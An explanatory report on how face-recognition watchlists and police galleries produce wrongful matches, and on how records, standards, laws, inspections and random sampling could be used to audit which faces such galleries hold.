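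One entry produced more than 900 alerts in five days at over 130 shops, from New York to Los Angeles. One person could not have caused them all. Between December 2019 and July 2020, the commission counted more than 2,000 alerts that came so soon after an alert for the same entry in a distant shop that one person could not plausibly have caused both.

An auditor could repeat this test at any chain using only the alert log, without the photographs or the customers' true identities. The test identifies entries that should be removed, but it misses a bad entry that produces false alerts in only one town. Rite Aid's staff could have run it at any time, but according to the commission, the company did not monitor how often its system was wrong.

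The harm was uneven partly because of where Rite Aid used face recognition. About 80% of its shops were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. The commission also found that the system was more likely to produce false alerts in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mainly White ones. The complaint does not separate the possible causes of this difference in false alerts, which include the software, the quality of the enrolled pictures and the mix of people in the gallery.

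The commission never had to prove these allegations, because Rite Aid settled. The company said that it fundamentally disagreed with them and that the system was a pilot in a limited number of shops, which it had ended before the investigation began.

### The right face on the wrong list

In May and June 2025, staff at two branches of Home Bargains, a British discount chain, told Danielle Horan to leave. The BBC reported that she learned only after repeated emails that someone had accused her of stealing about £10 worth of toilet roll, and that her picture was on the watchlist run by Facewatch, whose alerts go to other subscribing shops. Her bank statement showed that she had paid. Facewatch acknowledged that a review had confirmed this and said the shop had since given its staff more training.

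The software correctly matched the woman at the door to her picture on the list, but the accusation attached to the picture was wrong. A more accurate algorithm would only have matched her more reliably. NIST-style accuracy tests cannot detect such an error because they treat the enrolled record as correct. An auditor would have to check the accusation against evidence outside the gallery, such as the till records.

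Some misidentifications do not involve the gallery. In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's supermarket in London ejected Warren Rajah, who was not on Facewatch's list. The supermarket blamed human error, saying staff had approached the wrong person. To find out that he was not enrolled, Rajah had to send Facewatch a photograph of himself and a copy of his passport. He had no independent way to check the company's answer.

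### A protester in Vienna

The match in the Austrian case was apparently also correct, but the search was unlawful. Police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023 and later searched for his face in a central police database of more than 600,000 faces. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities dropped after finding no wrongdoing. The man learned of the search only when he used his right to see his data, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, published in July 2026 by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that brought his complaint.

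The police relied on a provision that lets them compare identification data. Parliament wrote it with fingerprint records in mind, and it does not mention face recognition. The data protection authority held that the provision was insufficient because the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires a law permitting such sensitive processing to be specific and to contain safeguards itself. The police had only internal rules. epicenter.works concludes that every Austrian search since 2020 based solely on that provision was unlawful.

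The decision concerns the use of the gallery more than its contents. The police must already have held a picture of the man for the match to succeed, and they may have obtained it lawfully. An audit that checked only where each image came from could pass a gallery that nobody was entitled to search with face recognition. epicenter.works also describes an Austrian who spent two months in prison after face recognition wrongly identified him as the leader of a criminal organisation.

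### How many searches go wrong

These cases show several ways a gallery can cause or worsen an error, but not how often it happens. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, as of June 2026. In the known cases, the mistake was usually easy to see or prove. Detectives realised after the arrests that Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff were not the people they wanted, and others had firm alibis. Jalil Richardson, whom a Florida sheriff's office misidentified as a car thief, spent over 50 days in jail before time sheets showed that he had been at work in North Carolina. Counts are unlikely to include innocent people who closely resembled the culprit and had been at home alone, or who pleaded guilty to get out of jail.

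Many defendants also never learn that police searched for their face. In 2024 the Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used face recognition in 15 US states, and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell the people they arrested about it. Dividing a dozen wrongful arrests by these 1,000 investigations would not give a reliable error rate, because the two counts cover different police forces and years, and both are incomplete.

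Police and vendors reply that errors are few compared with the number of searches, and that a match is only a lead. Vendors cite test scores above 99%. In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts from its live cameras, out of more than three million faces scanned. The count is credible because an officer speaks to the person soon after each alert. But the cameras compare faces with a watchlist of thousands under a strict threshold, so the result has little bearing on a search of millions of photographs with no threshold.

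Critics also use misleading figures. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, said in 2020 that the technology, used alone, would misidentify people 96% of the time. The software in the Williams case had to return 243 images, so even if it had found the thief, at least 99% of its list would probably have shown other people. Craig's figure and the vendors' test scores can both be accurate because they measure different things.

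The reply that a match is only a lead holds only if officers investigate further before making an arrest. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) cites a later Washington Post investigation, which found that officers often arrested the person the software had matched without investigating further. The post is from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that wants police use banned. The ACLU says that in all three known wrongful arrests in Detroit, the warrant request rested solely on a false match and a lineup built around it. The lineup experiment in the previous section suggests why a lineup adds so little when the face came from a large gallery.

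Dividing known errors by total uses can also make errors look rarer than they are. Federal agents had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times, according to court papers in Illinois. If the two wrong names in Oregon were the only mistakes, the error rate would be about one in 50,000. But those mistakes came out because a court examined one raid, and both scans described in the testimony were wrong.

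To test the claim that errors are few, a police force would have to record the outcome of every lead, including those that went nowhere. Suppose it sends detectives 1,000 names from face searches. Independent evidence later confirms 300 and rules out 40, and nobody follows up the other 660. Between 4% and 70% of the names could then be wrong. The 4% figure assumes that all 660 were correct, and dividing the 40 known errors by the number of searches instead of leads would give an even lower figure.

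Under its June 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed to an audit of all cases since 2017 in which its police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The audit should give the total number of these cases, which is needed to calculate how often such warrants named the wrong person, but it will leave out people whom detectives investigated and dropped without seeking a warrant. The results will also cover a practice that has since changed. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* reported in 2020 that the force had limited its searches to violent crimes, and the settlement now requires independent evidence before an arrest.

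An audit of warrants would reveal more about the gallery if it also recorded the matched image's source and date, its rank on the candidate list, and whether the list included other pictures of the same person. In the Williams case, those details came out only because he sued.

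## What operators record about a gallery

Robert Williams's lawyers could trace his arrest to an expired licence photo because Michigan's systems still held the details when he sued. An auditor can't use a lawsuit to trace each of millions of images, so an audit has to start from the operator's records.

A full provenance record for one enrolled image would cover eight things:

- its source, meaning who took the picture and who held it before the operator did
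- the dates when someone took it and when the operator enrolled it
- the legal basis for taking it, keeping it and searching it
- the identity check, meaning how somebody established whose face it is
- its quality
- any edits, and the version of the software that computed the template
- everyone who has received a copy
- the date for deleting it, and any event, such as an acquittal, that should bring that date forward

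Operators tend to hold parts of this in different systems, and no single standard appears to require all of it.

### The format police use to exchange faces

Police forces and border agencies exchange fingerprints and face images in a common file format. NIST's *Data Format for the Interchange of Fingerprint, Facial & Other Biometric Information* (2015) describes the 2015 edition, which stores face images in "Type-10" records with numbered fields. Some fields are mandatory, some depend on what the others contain, and many are optional.

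| Item | Field in the 2015 face record | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Agency that created the record | Yes |
| Source | Organisation that took the picture | No |
| Source | Link to the original from which someone cropped the face | No |
| Date | Date of capture | Yes, but parts may be zeros |
| Quality | Type of picture, from "unknown" to "best practice mugshot" | Yes, for faces |
| Quality | Scores from quality software | In some cases |
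| Edits | Time, software and description of each processing step | No |
| Edits | Hash of the image file | No |
| Legal basis | None | |
| Deletion date | None | |

An agency can fill in the mandatory fields with almost no information. If it doesn't know the full date of the picture, it enters zeros for the unknown parts. NIST guidance from 2010 told senders who lacked a source agency to enter "UNKNOWN". Even a completed source field may not show where the picture came from. If a detective saves a suspect's picture from a social network and sends it on, the source field would name the detective's own force. The record would identify the web page only if the detective used one of the optional fields.

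The person's name is usually sent in a separate record, whose fields each group of agencies defines for itself. An arrest transmission can also include 14 fingerprint images and six palm prints, which let the receiving agency check the name against prints it already has. Prints confirm identity much better than a web caption does, but they help an auditor only if the agency keeps the link to them when it loads the face into a gallery.

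The format records edits in two ways. The optional processing field holds the time of each step, the software used and a description. Users can also keep an audit log of differences between transmissions. *ITL Type 98 Information Assurance Record* (Albertine, 2011) says the log covers whether someone added, modified, deleted or corrupted a field, which field it was, its old value, who made the change and why. An agency that keeps the log must fill in all of these except the reason.

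The hash is a string of 64 characters that software computes from the image file. Two identical files have the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. NIST included it so that a receiving agency could quickly check whether it already held a picture. An auditor could also use it to look for one force's deleted photographs in another force's gallery, as long as nobody had resized or recompressed them.

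Counting people by group is also difficult. When agencies voted on the 2025 edition, the US Department of Homeland Security objected that the draft had no field for a person's sex. NIST replied that it was too late to add one and deferred the question to an addendum in 2026. Agencies can define their own field, but an auditor comparing two galleries may find the field defined differently in each.

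The logs, hashes and source links date from the 2011 edition, according to NIST's history of the format, so agencies have had 15 years to adopt them. The 2025 edition, which voters approved in January 2026, is meant to be backward compatible, as earlier ones were. A group of agencies can make an optional field compulsory for its members without waiting for another edition, by using what the standard calls an application profile. If the FBI did this for the hash and the processing field, every force that sends it photographs would have to fill them in.

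### Standards for image quality and group differences

ISO/IEC 29794-5:2025 is an international standard for measuring face image quality. According to the catalogue entry from INCITS (2025), the American committee that adopted it, the standard sets requirements for software that measures how closely a picture matches an ideal portrait, and enrolment is one of its three intended uses. One expert in the NIST ballot discussion explained that the standard governs the measurements and is not meant to set new rules for photographs or photographers. An operator could therefore meet the standard with a gallery of blurred stills, as long as it measured the blur correctly.

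Quality is still one of the easiest items to audit, because anyone with the image and the same software can recompute the score, whatever the operator recorded. Two participants in the ballot, the consultancy Accenture and Canada's immigration department, asked NIST to align the picture types in its exchange format with the quality standard. NIST deferred the request to the 2026 addendum, for which it planned a working group on images for automated facial recognition.

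ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, describes how to estimate and report differences in a biometric system's error rates between demographic groups. An operator who followed it would have the false match rates needed for the formulas in the third section, but would still need the number of people enrolled from each group, which can only come from the gallery. Another standard, ISO/IEC 9868:2025, covers systems that identify people who are not actively cooperating, such as passers-by. It includes evaluation both before and after deployment, according to INCITS (2025). The evaluation after deployment would be a natural time to count who is enrolled, since the operator has filled the gallery by then.

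### Documentation written for training data

Machine learning researchers have worked on a similar problem for longer, because developers often trained models on collections whose origins nobody had recorded. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and six colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet of an electronic component. The document explains why the dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, what it should be used for, and who distributes and maintains it.

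Many of the questions apply to a gallery unchanged. Did the people in the data know about the collection, and did they consent? Does the dataset identify subgroups, such as by age or sex, and how are they distributed? Are there limits on how long the data may be kept? A police force could answer the questions about motives and collection once and revise its answers when its policy changed.

The questions about contents are harder, because the answers go out of date. Suppose a gallery holds a million images on 1 January, when the force writes its datasheet, and staff add 2,000 and delete 1,500 every day. A year later it holds 1,182,500 images, and between 38% and 85% of them were there when the force wrote the datasheet, depending on which ones staff deleted. The version of the training data that matters is the one the developer used to train the model, which doesn't change afterwards, but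 the version of a gallery that matters is the one on the day of each search. An operator would need to publish the counts regularly and be able to reconstruct the gallery as it stood on any past date.

Later standards cover much the same information in machine-readable form. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published data provenance standards in 2024 that include a dataset's source, its method of collection, the location of any consent documents and its permitted uses. These describe a dataset as a whole. PROV, an older web standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, suits individual images better. It describes an item, the activity that produced it and the people or organisations responsible. An operator could use it to record which photograph a template came from, which version of the vendor's software computed the template and who ran the software.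 If staff then deleted the photograph, the record would show which template they also had to delete.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act bans building face databases by untargeted scraping, and it also has two articles on records that are relevant to galleries. Article 10, on data quality, applies to "training, validation and testing data sets". It requires them to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Developers must also have procedures that cover "the origin of data" and, for personal data, "the original purpose of the data collection".

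An auditor would ask these questions about a gallery, but Article 10 doesn't require the operator to answer them. It covers the data sets that developers use to build and evaluate a model, and the operator's gallery is not one of them. Article 26 does require operators to ensure that "input data" is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that they control it. A regulator could try to treat the gallery as input data, but the Act's logging article seems to distinguish the two.

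That article, Article 12, requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- "the reference database against which input data has been checked by the system"
- the input data for which the search led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

An auditor or a defendant could learn from the second item which gallery the police searched, which the public record of most wrongful arrests doesn't show. But the item only requires the operator to identify the database, not its contents. An operator could probably comply by logging "custody images" for every search, even though the set of custody images changes every day. Logging a version number for the gallery would solve this if the operator could restore that version. The required log also omits the probes from searches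 that match nobody, so an auditor couldn't use it to work out what share of searches were mate-absent.

Operators must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. A log kept for only six months would have been deleted before police arrested Williams, about ten months after the search that found his portrait.

None of this applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics among the affected fields, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also gives the December 2027 date.

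The Act's logging requirements don't cover verification or systems under its military and national security exemption. A passport office that searches for duplicates among its applicants' photographs may also fall outside them, because the Act defines remote identification as taking place without a person's active involvement. The 2024 text gives the EU's large border and police databases, including the Entry/Exit System, until the end of 2030 to comply.

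Systems on the market before the deadline have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though the 2024 text requires those meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas notes that the Omnibus clarified which systems benefit from this grace period. The Commission had proposed that one unit lawfully on sale before the deadline would cover later units of the same model. Adding a million faces to a gallery would probably not count as a design change, so a private operator's gallery could grow for years without bringing its system under the Act's logging rules.

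### Data protection records

Article 24 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires each police body to keep a written record of its data processing. The record must cover the purposes, the kinds of people and data involved, who receives the data, the legal basis and, where possible, the time limits for deletion. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to record most of the same things, but not the legal basis. These records describe whole categories, so a force could write one entry for all its custody images, and the entry would be accurate even if thousands of the images were overdue for deletion.

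Article 25 of the directive requires something closer to a history of each image. Police systems must log each time someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must make it possible to find out why and when it happened and, as far as possible, who did it and who received the data. Data protection authorities can ask to see the logs. The directive let member states give some older systems until May 2023 to comply, and in exceptional cases until May 2026. Britain adopted similar rules in 2018, but in 2025 Parliament removed the requirement to log the reason.

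The directive has another rule that would help with the booking photographs of people who were never convicted. It tells police to distinguish, "where applicable and as far as possible", between suspects, convicted people, victims and others. British law has a similar rule, with a similar qualification, which was already law in 2018, the year ministers told Parliament that police computers couldn't link custody images to the outcomes of cases. Because of the qualification, an operator with an old enough system can formally meet the duty and still have no field for whether a person was convicted.

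### What two police policies require

In the US, most of the rules come from the agencies themselves. The state police in Indiana run the Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center, which searches faces for other forces. Its *Face Recognition Policy* (2026) requires the centre to record the source of all the information it keeps and label the information's quality. Staff rate the source, for example, as reliable, usually reliable, unreliable or unknown, and the content as confirmed, probable, doubtful or impossible to judge. They must reconsider the label when new information affects it, and must correct, delete or stop using information once they learn that it is wrong or obsolete, or that its source had no authority to gather it.

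Applied to each face, these rules would cover source, quality and part of the legal basis. But they are general rules for intelligence, from tips to reports of suspicious activity, and an analyst can't easily judge whether a booking photograph is "probable". The main text doesn't name the databases the centre searches. Other agencies keep control of their own pictures, and so of the records about them. For commercial databases, the centre will "make every effort" to deal only with companies that assure it they collect personal data lawfully. Clearview has always maintained that it does, so it could presumably give that assurance.

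The policy has only one sentence on removing people. It requires the centre to purge anyone "confirmed to be innocent" as soon as someone notifies it, but doesn't explain who confirms innocence or who has to notify the centre. Prosecutors usually drop cases without declaring anyone innocent, so the sentence may cover very few people. The centre must also audit its systems at random at least once a year, but to check whether users follow the rules, not whether the images should be in the gallery.

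Ten years earlier, Georgetown's The Perpetual Line-Up proposed a stricter policy for police forces to copy. Under its *Model Face Recognition Use Policy*, a system searches only mugshots, and staff update the gallery twice a year to remove people who were never charged, whose charges were dropped or who were acquitted. If a court expunges someone's record, staff remove the picture at once. Probe photographs don't enter the gallery, but a picture of an unidentified suspect can go into a separate file if there is probable cause to believe that the person committed a felony. Staff remove that picture once they identify the person.

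The researchers based the twice-yearly removals on an interview with a Michigan State Police manager, who described them as existing practice under state law, so a large force could do this in 2016. The practice covered only mugshots and would not have helped Williams, whose picture came from a licence. It can also leave a cleared person in the gallery for almost six months. Its main advantage over Indiana's rule is that nobody has to ask, but it needs a working link between the gallery and the courts.

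Links between agencies are often the weak point. In *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition*, a RAND Corporation study, Peterson, Jackson and colleagues (2023) list oversight and data quality among their concerns about networks that pool millions of images from several states.

### A specimen record

Suppose that a county sheriff in the US books a man for theft on 14 March 2022 and sends his photograph to a state gallery in the 2015 format. The prosecutor drops the case on 9 June. The sheriff's staff fill in every mandatory field and few others. An auditor who opens the man's entry in 2026 might see this:

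| Item | Entry | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Source | County sheriff's office | Whether the sheriff's staff took the picture or copied it from somewhere |
| Dates | Captured 14 March 2022; enrolment date blank | Which past searches could have returned him |
| Legal basis | No field | Whether the law that allowed the photograph also allows face searches |
| Identity check | Fingerprints taken at booking | Whether anyone compared them with earlier prints |
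| Quality | "Basic mugshot"; no score | Nothing, if the auditor can open the image and measure it |
| Edits | Blank | Whether nobody edited the picture or nobody kept a log |
| Sharing | Blank | Whether the FBI, another state or a mugshot website has a copy |
| Deletion date | "See retention schedule" | That the prosecutor dropped the case |

A blank field in a gallery's records could mean either that the gallery was never edited or that no one logged the edits. Blanks about sharing are ambiguous in the same way. An operator could easily fix this by having staff enter "none" when there is nothing to report.

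The last row shows the most harmful case. Better data entry at the sheriff's office wouldn't have prevented it, because every entry was correct on the day the staff made it. The prosecutor dropped the charge three months later, and nobody had a duty to pass that on. Under the Indiana policy, the man would stay in the gallery until somebody notified the centre, and perhaps afterwards, if a dropped charge doesn't count as proof of innocence. Under the Georgetown policy, with updates on 1 January and 1 July, he would be removed 22 days after the prosecutor's decision.

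### The operator writes the record

The operator, or an agency or company that supplies it, writes the entries in every record described so far, so even a full set shows only what the operator claims about its gallery. Outside inspections show whether such claims have held up.

The most basic problem is missing records. If staff load 50,000 pictures without recording them, the existing records can all be accurate, and an auditor who reads only those records will find nothing wrong. To notice the gap, the auditor has to compare the number of templates in the live system with the number of records. The AI Act's log has a similar weakness, since an operator could run a second gallery on a system without logging, and the first system's log would not show it.

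Some entries are harder to falsify than others because they point to documents that somebody else holds. A booking number leads to the arresting force's custody register, and a court case number leads to a public docket with the outcome. For a scraped picture, an auditor can check the address of the web page as long as the page or an archived copy still exists. An auditor can't check an entry such as "lawfully obtained" or "source: reliable". An operator that wanted outsiders to believe its records would include as many references that can be checked as it could. If the sheriff's form in the specimen had also included the court case number, an auditor could have found out within minutes that the man's picture was overdue for removal.

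## What inspections and access requests have found

Operators write their own records, so an outsider has to compare those records with the images. Regulators and government auditors have the legal right to demand documents and question staff, and some can inspect the gallery itself. Members of the public can use data protection law to ask an operator whether its gallery includes their face.

Most inspections of face galleries have examined the operator's rules and paperwork. Auditors of two other matching lists, one of DNA profiles and one of known child abuse images, have also checked the entries one at a time.

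### The UK data protection regulator

The ICO began its series of police audits with South Wales Police and Gwent Police in 2025. It looked at how the two forces governed facial recognition, trained staff, decided how long to keep images and assessed the effects on people's privacy. The ICO (2025) warned that the results did not amount to approval for every other force.

The ICO usually audits by reading policies, interviewing staff and reviewing a selection of documents. This can reveal that a force has no schedule for deleting images, or has one that nobody follows. Auditors can't tell how many images are overdue for deletion or filed under the wrong name unless they also check a sample of the gallery entries.

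The public learned even less than the auditors did. As Computer Weekly pointed out, the published summary gave only the priority of each recommendation and whether it concerned live or retrospective searches. The police welcomed the audit as independent assurance and said the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and had produced no false alerts for several years. Like the Metropolitan Police's count of false alerts, those results come from live cameras and have little bearing on searches of custody images.

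The ICO next audited Leicestershire Police, which did not use live cameras at the time, on its searches of stored images. It also audited Essex Police, which had already paused its live cameras after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). An evaluation of the software Essex used, from the Israeli company Corsight, shows why a bias test must account for the watchlist. The false positive identification rate was 1 in 5,700 with 18,000 images on the list and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800 images, as the formula for gallery size predicts. The software recognised the same share of enrolled people in both cases. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports these figures and the ICO's advice that forces should include the make-up of the watchlist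 when they test for bias.

The ICO also told Leicestershire Police to document its searches of the Police National Database. Leicestershire controls only the images it contributed to that shared gallery, so an auditor who visits one force can check who searched the database and why, but not where most of the images came from.

In August 2026, the ICO summarised its findings from five police forces. It had made 107 recommendations, and the forces had accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition* that the forces complied better in live searches than in retrospective ones. They needed clearer records of what personal information they used, where it came from and who received it. They also needed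 to ensure that images for retrospective searches came from "appropriate sources" and were not kept too long.

The gap between live and retrospective searches is unsurprising, because officers put together a live watchlist for each deployment under recent national guidance, while the custody gallery used for retrospective searches contains pictures that forces added over decades under whatever rules applied at the time.

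The ICO's audit of London's Metropolitan Police, published in November 2026, made 29 recommendations, compared with an average of about 21 for the five forces. These counts are a poor guide to which gallery is worse, because a recommendation might concern anything from a missing signature to a million images, and a force that uses the technology in more ways gives auditors more to comment on. Auditors also can't review the Metropolitan Police's past live watchlists, because the force deletes them.

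### Custody images that police should have deleted

The Home Office asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to investigate after the National Physical Laboratory found bias in the Police National Database's software. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reports that the Forensic Science Regulator would support the inspection, and that the police had reissued their training and guidance in the meantime.

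In November 2026, the inspectorate reported that UK police had run 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March, and that 74% of them returned at least one possible match. Some officers relied on those matches without enough other checks, and forces did not always log their searches. Forces also held custody images that they should have deleted. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article that cites the inspectorate's announcement, describes these findings. CaraComp sells face comparison software.

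A 74% match rate doesn't show how many of the matches were correct. If 70% of the people police searched for were in the gallery and the software found them all, the other 4% of searches would be false positives, giving an FPIR of 13% for people who were not enrolled. If only half were in the gallery and the software again found them all, the FPIR would be 48%. Inspectors could estimate the share of correct matches to within about five percentage points by following up a random 400 of the roughly 216,000 searches that returned somebody, if the case files held enough evidence to judge each one.

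Inspectors had been finding custody images that were overdue for deletion for years. The biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, who oversees police use of biometric data, inspected 17 forces over two years. Eleven did not review and delete custody images unless somebody asked them to, according to Liberty Investigates' *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they're cleared*. Many forces told inspectors that deletion was difficult because it was largely manual. Computer Weekly reported that the commissioner's annual report for 2023–24 found forces still keeping and using images of people they had arrested but never charged, more than a decade after the High Court ruled against the practice.

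Estimates of how many images the Police National Database holds unlawfully differ by about a factor of ten. Fraser Sampson, then the commissioner for England and Wales, said in February 2023 that there were probably "several million". Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, put the number at "hundreds of thousands" in a 2025 review, according to Computer Weekly. Both had better access than almost any outsider, so their disagreement suggests that nobody had counted the images or taken a sample large enough to estimate the number.

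The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* concluded that Scottish police's use of retrospective searches was lawful and ethical, although no legislation deals specifically with them. The review argues that officers have compared crime scene pictures with photographs of people they had previously arrested for at least 120 years, and that the software only produces a shortlist faster. This is a fair description of what the examiner does, but it is less persuasive about the gallery, since no officer in 1905 could have searched millions of photographs to investigate a minor theft.

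The review also found that some custody images were so poor that searches would miss the people in them. Keeping these images intrudes on people's privacy and does little to help investigators, so removing or replacing them should be one of the less controversial results of an audit.

Scotland's police inspectorate, HMICS, had audited the same searches earlier. Its *Audit and assurance review of the use of the facial search functionality* examined the rules for retaining and removing images, and mapped the technical and administrative links between Scotland's criminal history system and the UK database. Auditors can use such a map to find remaining copies of a photograph that staff have deleted from the Scottish system. They can see whether the deletion should also reach the UK database, then check whether it did.

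### American audits of access and policy

In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that an FBI unit that runs face searches for investigators had access to 411.9 million photographs. Only about 30 million were in the FBI's own gallery. The others belonged to the State Department, the Defense Department and 16 states, most of which let the FBI search driving-licence portraits or request searches of them.

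GAO's auditors read policies, privacy notices and test results and interviewed officials, but did not check a sample of the photographs. They found that the FBI had published legally required privacy documents late and had not audited whether users followed its rules. In the FBI's tests of its own system, lists of 50 candidates included the right person 86% of the time, but users could request lists as short as two. The FBI had not measured how often the system returned the wrong people, because it treated the results only as leads, and it had not checked the accuracy of its partners' systems.

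The FBI disagreed about the partners, arguing that it had no authority to set accuracy standards for other agencies' systems. That may be legally correct, but it means the agency running a search isn't responsible for the images, and the agency holding them may know little about the search. When GAO returned to the subject in 2019, the FBI unit had access to 641 million photographs, over 50 percent more than three years earlier, and most of the six recommendations from 2016 were still not fully in place.

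New York City's audit examined whether the police department complied with a 2020 law that requires it to publish how it uses each surveillance technology. The city's Department of Investigation checks compliance, and its inspector general for the police reported on facial recognition on 17 November 2026. The police largely complied with the law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. The police said they were reviewing the report.

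The report includes a letter from the Legal Aid Society, which represents defendants who can't afford a lawyer, describing the case of Trevis Williams. The society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, including his. Police held Williams for two days, and the case continued for a time after his lawyers told prosecutors they had evidence that he was elsewhere.

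His case also suggests a test of the gallery. New York law generally requires police to destroy or return a person's photographs if the case is dismissed. Williams's case was dismissed, so the picture police took of him in April 2025 should no longer be in their gallery. An inspector could take 1,000 dismissed cases from court records and look for each person's booking photograph in the police system. If 50 of the photographs were still there, the police would be failing to remove about one in twenty. Because the list would come from the courts, the police could not influence which cases the inspector checked.

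### Auditing DNA profiles and child abuse images

The US Justice Department's inspector general already does similar audits for DNA. State and local crime laboratories send profiles to the FBI's national database. They may enter a crime-scene profile only if it came from evidence of a crime and probably belongs to the perpetrator. If staff entered the profile of the victim, or of a partner who left DNA there innocently, a later match could lead police to the wrong person.

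The inspector general's auditors visit a laboratory, select some of its profiles, often about 100, and pull the case file for each. They check that the profile in the database agrees with the one in the file and that the evidence made it eligible. Reports commonly list a few profiles that fail, and the laboratory then removes them. A review of policies alone can't check individual entries against the evidence.

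Auditing a sample of profiles suits DNA laboratories because they have to keep a file on each case and hold far fewer records than a national face gallery, so 100 profiles may be a meaningful share of the total. Even so, finding no faults in a sample of 100 is consistent with a fault rate of up to 3%, or about 90 faulty profiles in a laboratory that holds 3,000. Auditors also often pick profiles by judgement instead of at random, which helps them find problems but means they can't generalize the result to the other profiles.

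Lists of known child abuse images are harder for outsiders to check, because almost nobody may lawfully look at the pictures. Online companies use the lists to detect copies of images that investigators have already identified. A list contains a hash of each image, so a company can check uploads against it without holding the images. Some of these are perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when a picture is resized or recompressed, unlike the file hashes in the police exchange format. American companies must report the abuse images they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that also maintains the main US list. A family photograph added to that list by mistake could therefore lead police to investigate an innocent parent.

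In 2023 the centre hired Concentrix, an outsourcing company, to check the list. The reviewers examined 538,922 images and videos and confirmed that 99.99% met the legal definition. Allowing for rounding, between 27 and 81 did not. The centre paid for the audit, so it was less independent than a regulator's, but the reviewers looked at the material itself and produced an error rate.

This method would not work for a face gallery. The reviewers could decide whether an image belonged on the list by looking at it, but a portrait doesn't show whether the prosecutor dropped the charges, whether the name is right or whether the person agreed to a search. An auditor has to find those facts elsewhere, which takes longer. If tracing one custody image to its case outcome took 20 minutes, checking 16 million would take about 3,000 people a full year, while one person could check 1,000 in about nine weeks.

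### What a random sample can prove

An auditor who can't check every entry can check some at random and calculate how many faults the rest could contain. Let p be the share of entries that are faulty. The chance that one random entry is sound is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all sound is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest fault rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect sample, auditors usually set this chance to 5%:

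(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.3%.

If a sample of 1,000 images contains no faults, the 95% upper limit on the gallery's fault rate is about 0.3%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. At any higher rate, a sample of that size would contain at least one fault more than 95% of the time. The Police National Database holds 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. In a gallery of about that size, with 16 million images, 0.3% is about 48,000 images. A sample with no faults would therefore rule out a fault rate of 1% or more, but the gallery could still include tens of thousands of people who should not be there.

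A random sample of 1,000 images gives almost the same percentage limit for a gallery of one million as for one of 70 billion, but 0.3% of 70 billion is 210 million images.

Sampling is much worse at finding a few particular entries. Suppose an officer has added ten pictures of a former partner, or a government has added ten journalists. Each has a chance of 1,000 in 16 million of being in the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is

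1 − (1 − 1,000/16,000,000)^10 ≈ 0.06%,

or about one in 1,600. The table compares this with larger numbers of faulty entries and with a sample 50 times the size. The second row uses the error rate of the abuse-image list.

| Faulty entries among 16 million | Chance that 1,000 random entries include one or more | Chance that 50,000 do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06% | 3% |
| 1,600 | 10% | 99% |
| 16,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
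| 48,000 | 95% | almost 100% |

The auditor would have to check about 4.1 million images, a quarter of the gallery, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the ten planted entries. An auditor who suspects this kind of abuse would do better to look at who added entries without a case number or outside working hours, if the system logs this information.

A modest sample is very informative about widespread faults, though. It could have settled the disagreement between the two biometrics commissioners. If 300,000 of 19 million custody images were unlawful, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 16 of them. If three million were, it would include about 158. These results are far enough apart that auditors could tell which estimate was closer despite some mistakes and missing files. The inspectorate, the commissioners and the Home Office have all had reason to want the answer, and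 under the assumption above, finding it would take one person about nine weeks.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor can detect only four in five faults from the paperwork, the upper limit after finding none in a sample of 1,000 rises from 48,000 faulty images to about 60,000. Missing files should also count as faults, or at least as a separate category, because an operator could otherwise improve its result by losing records.

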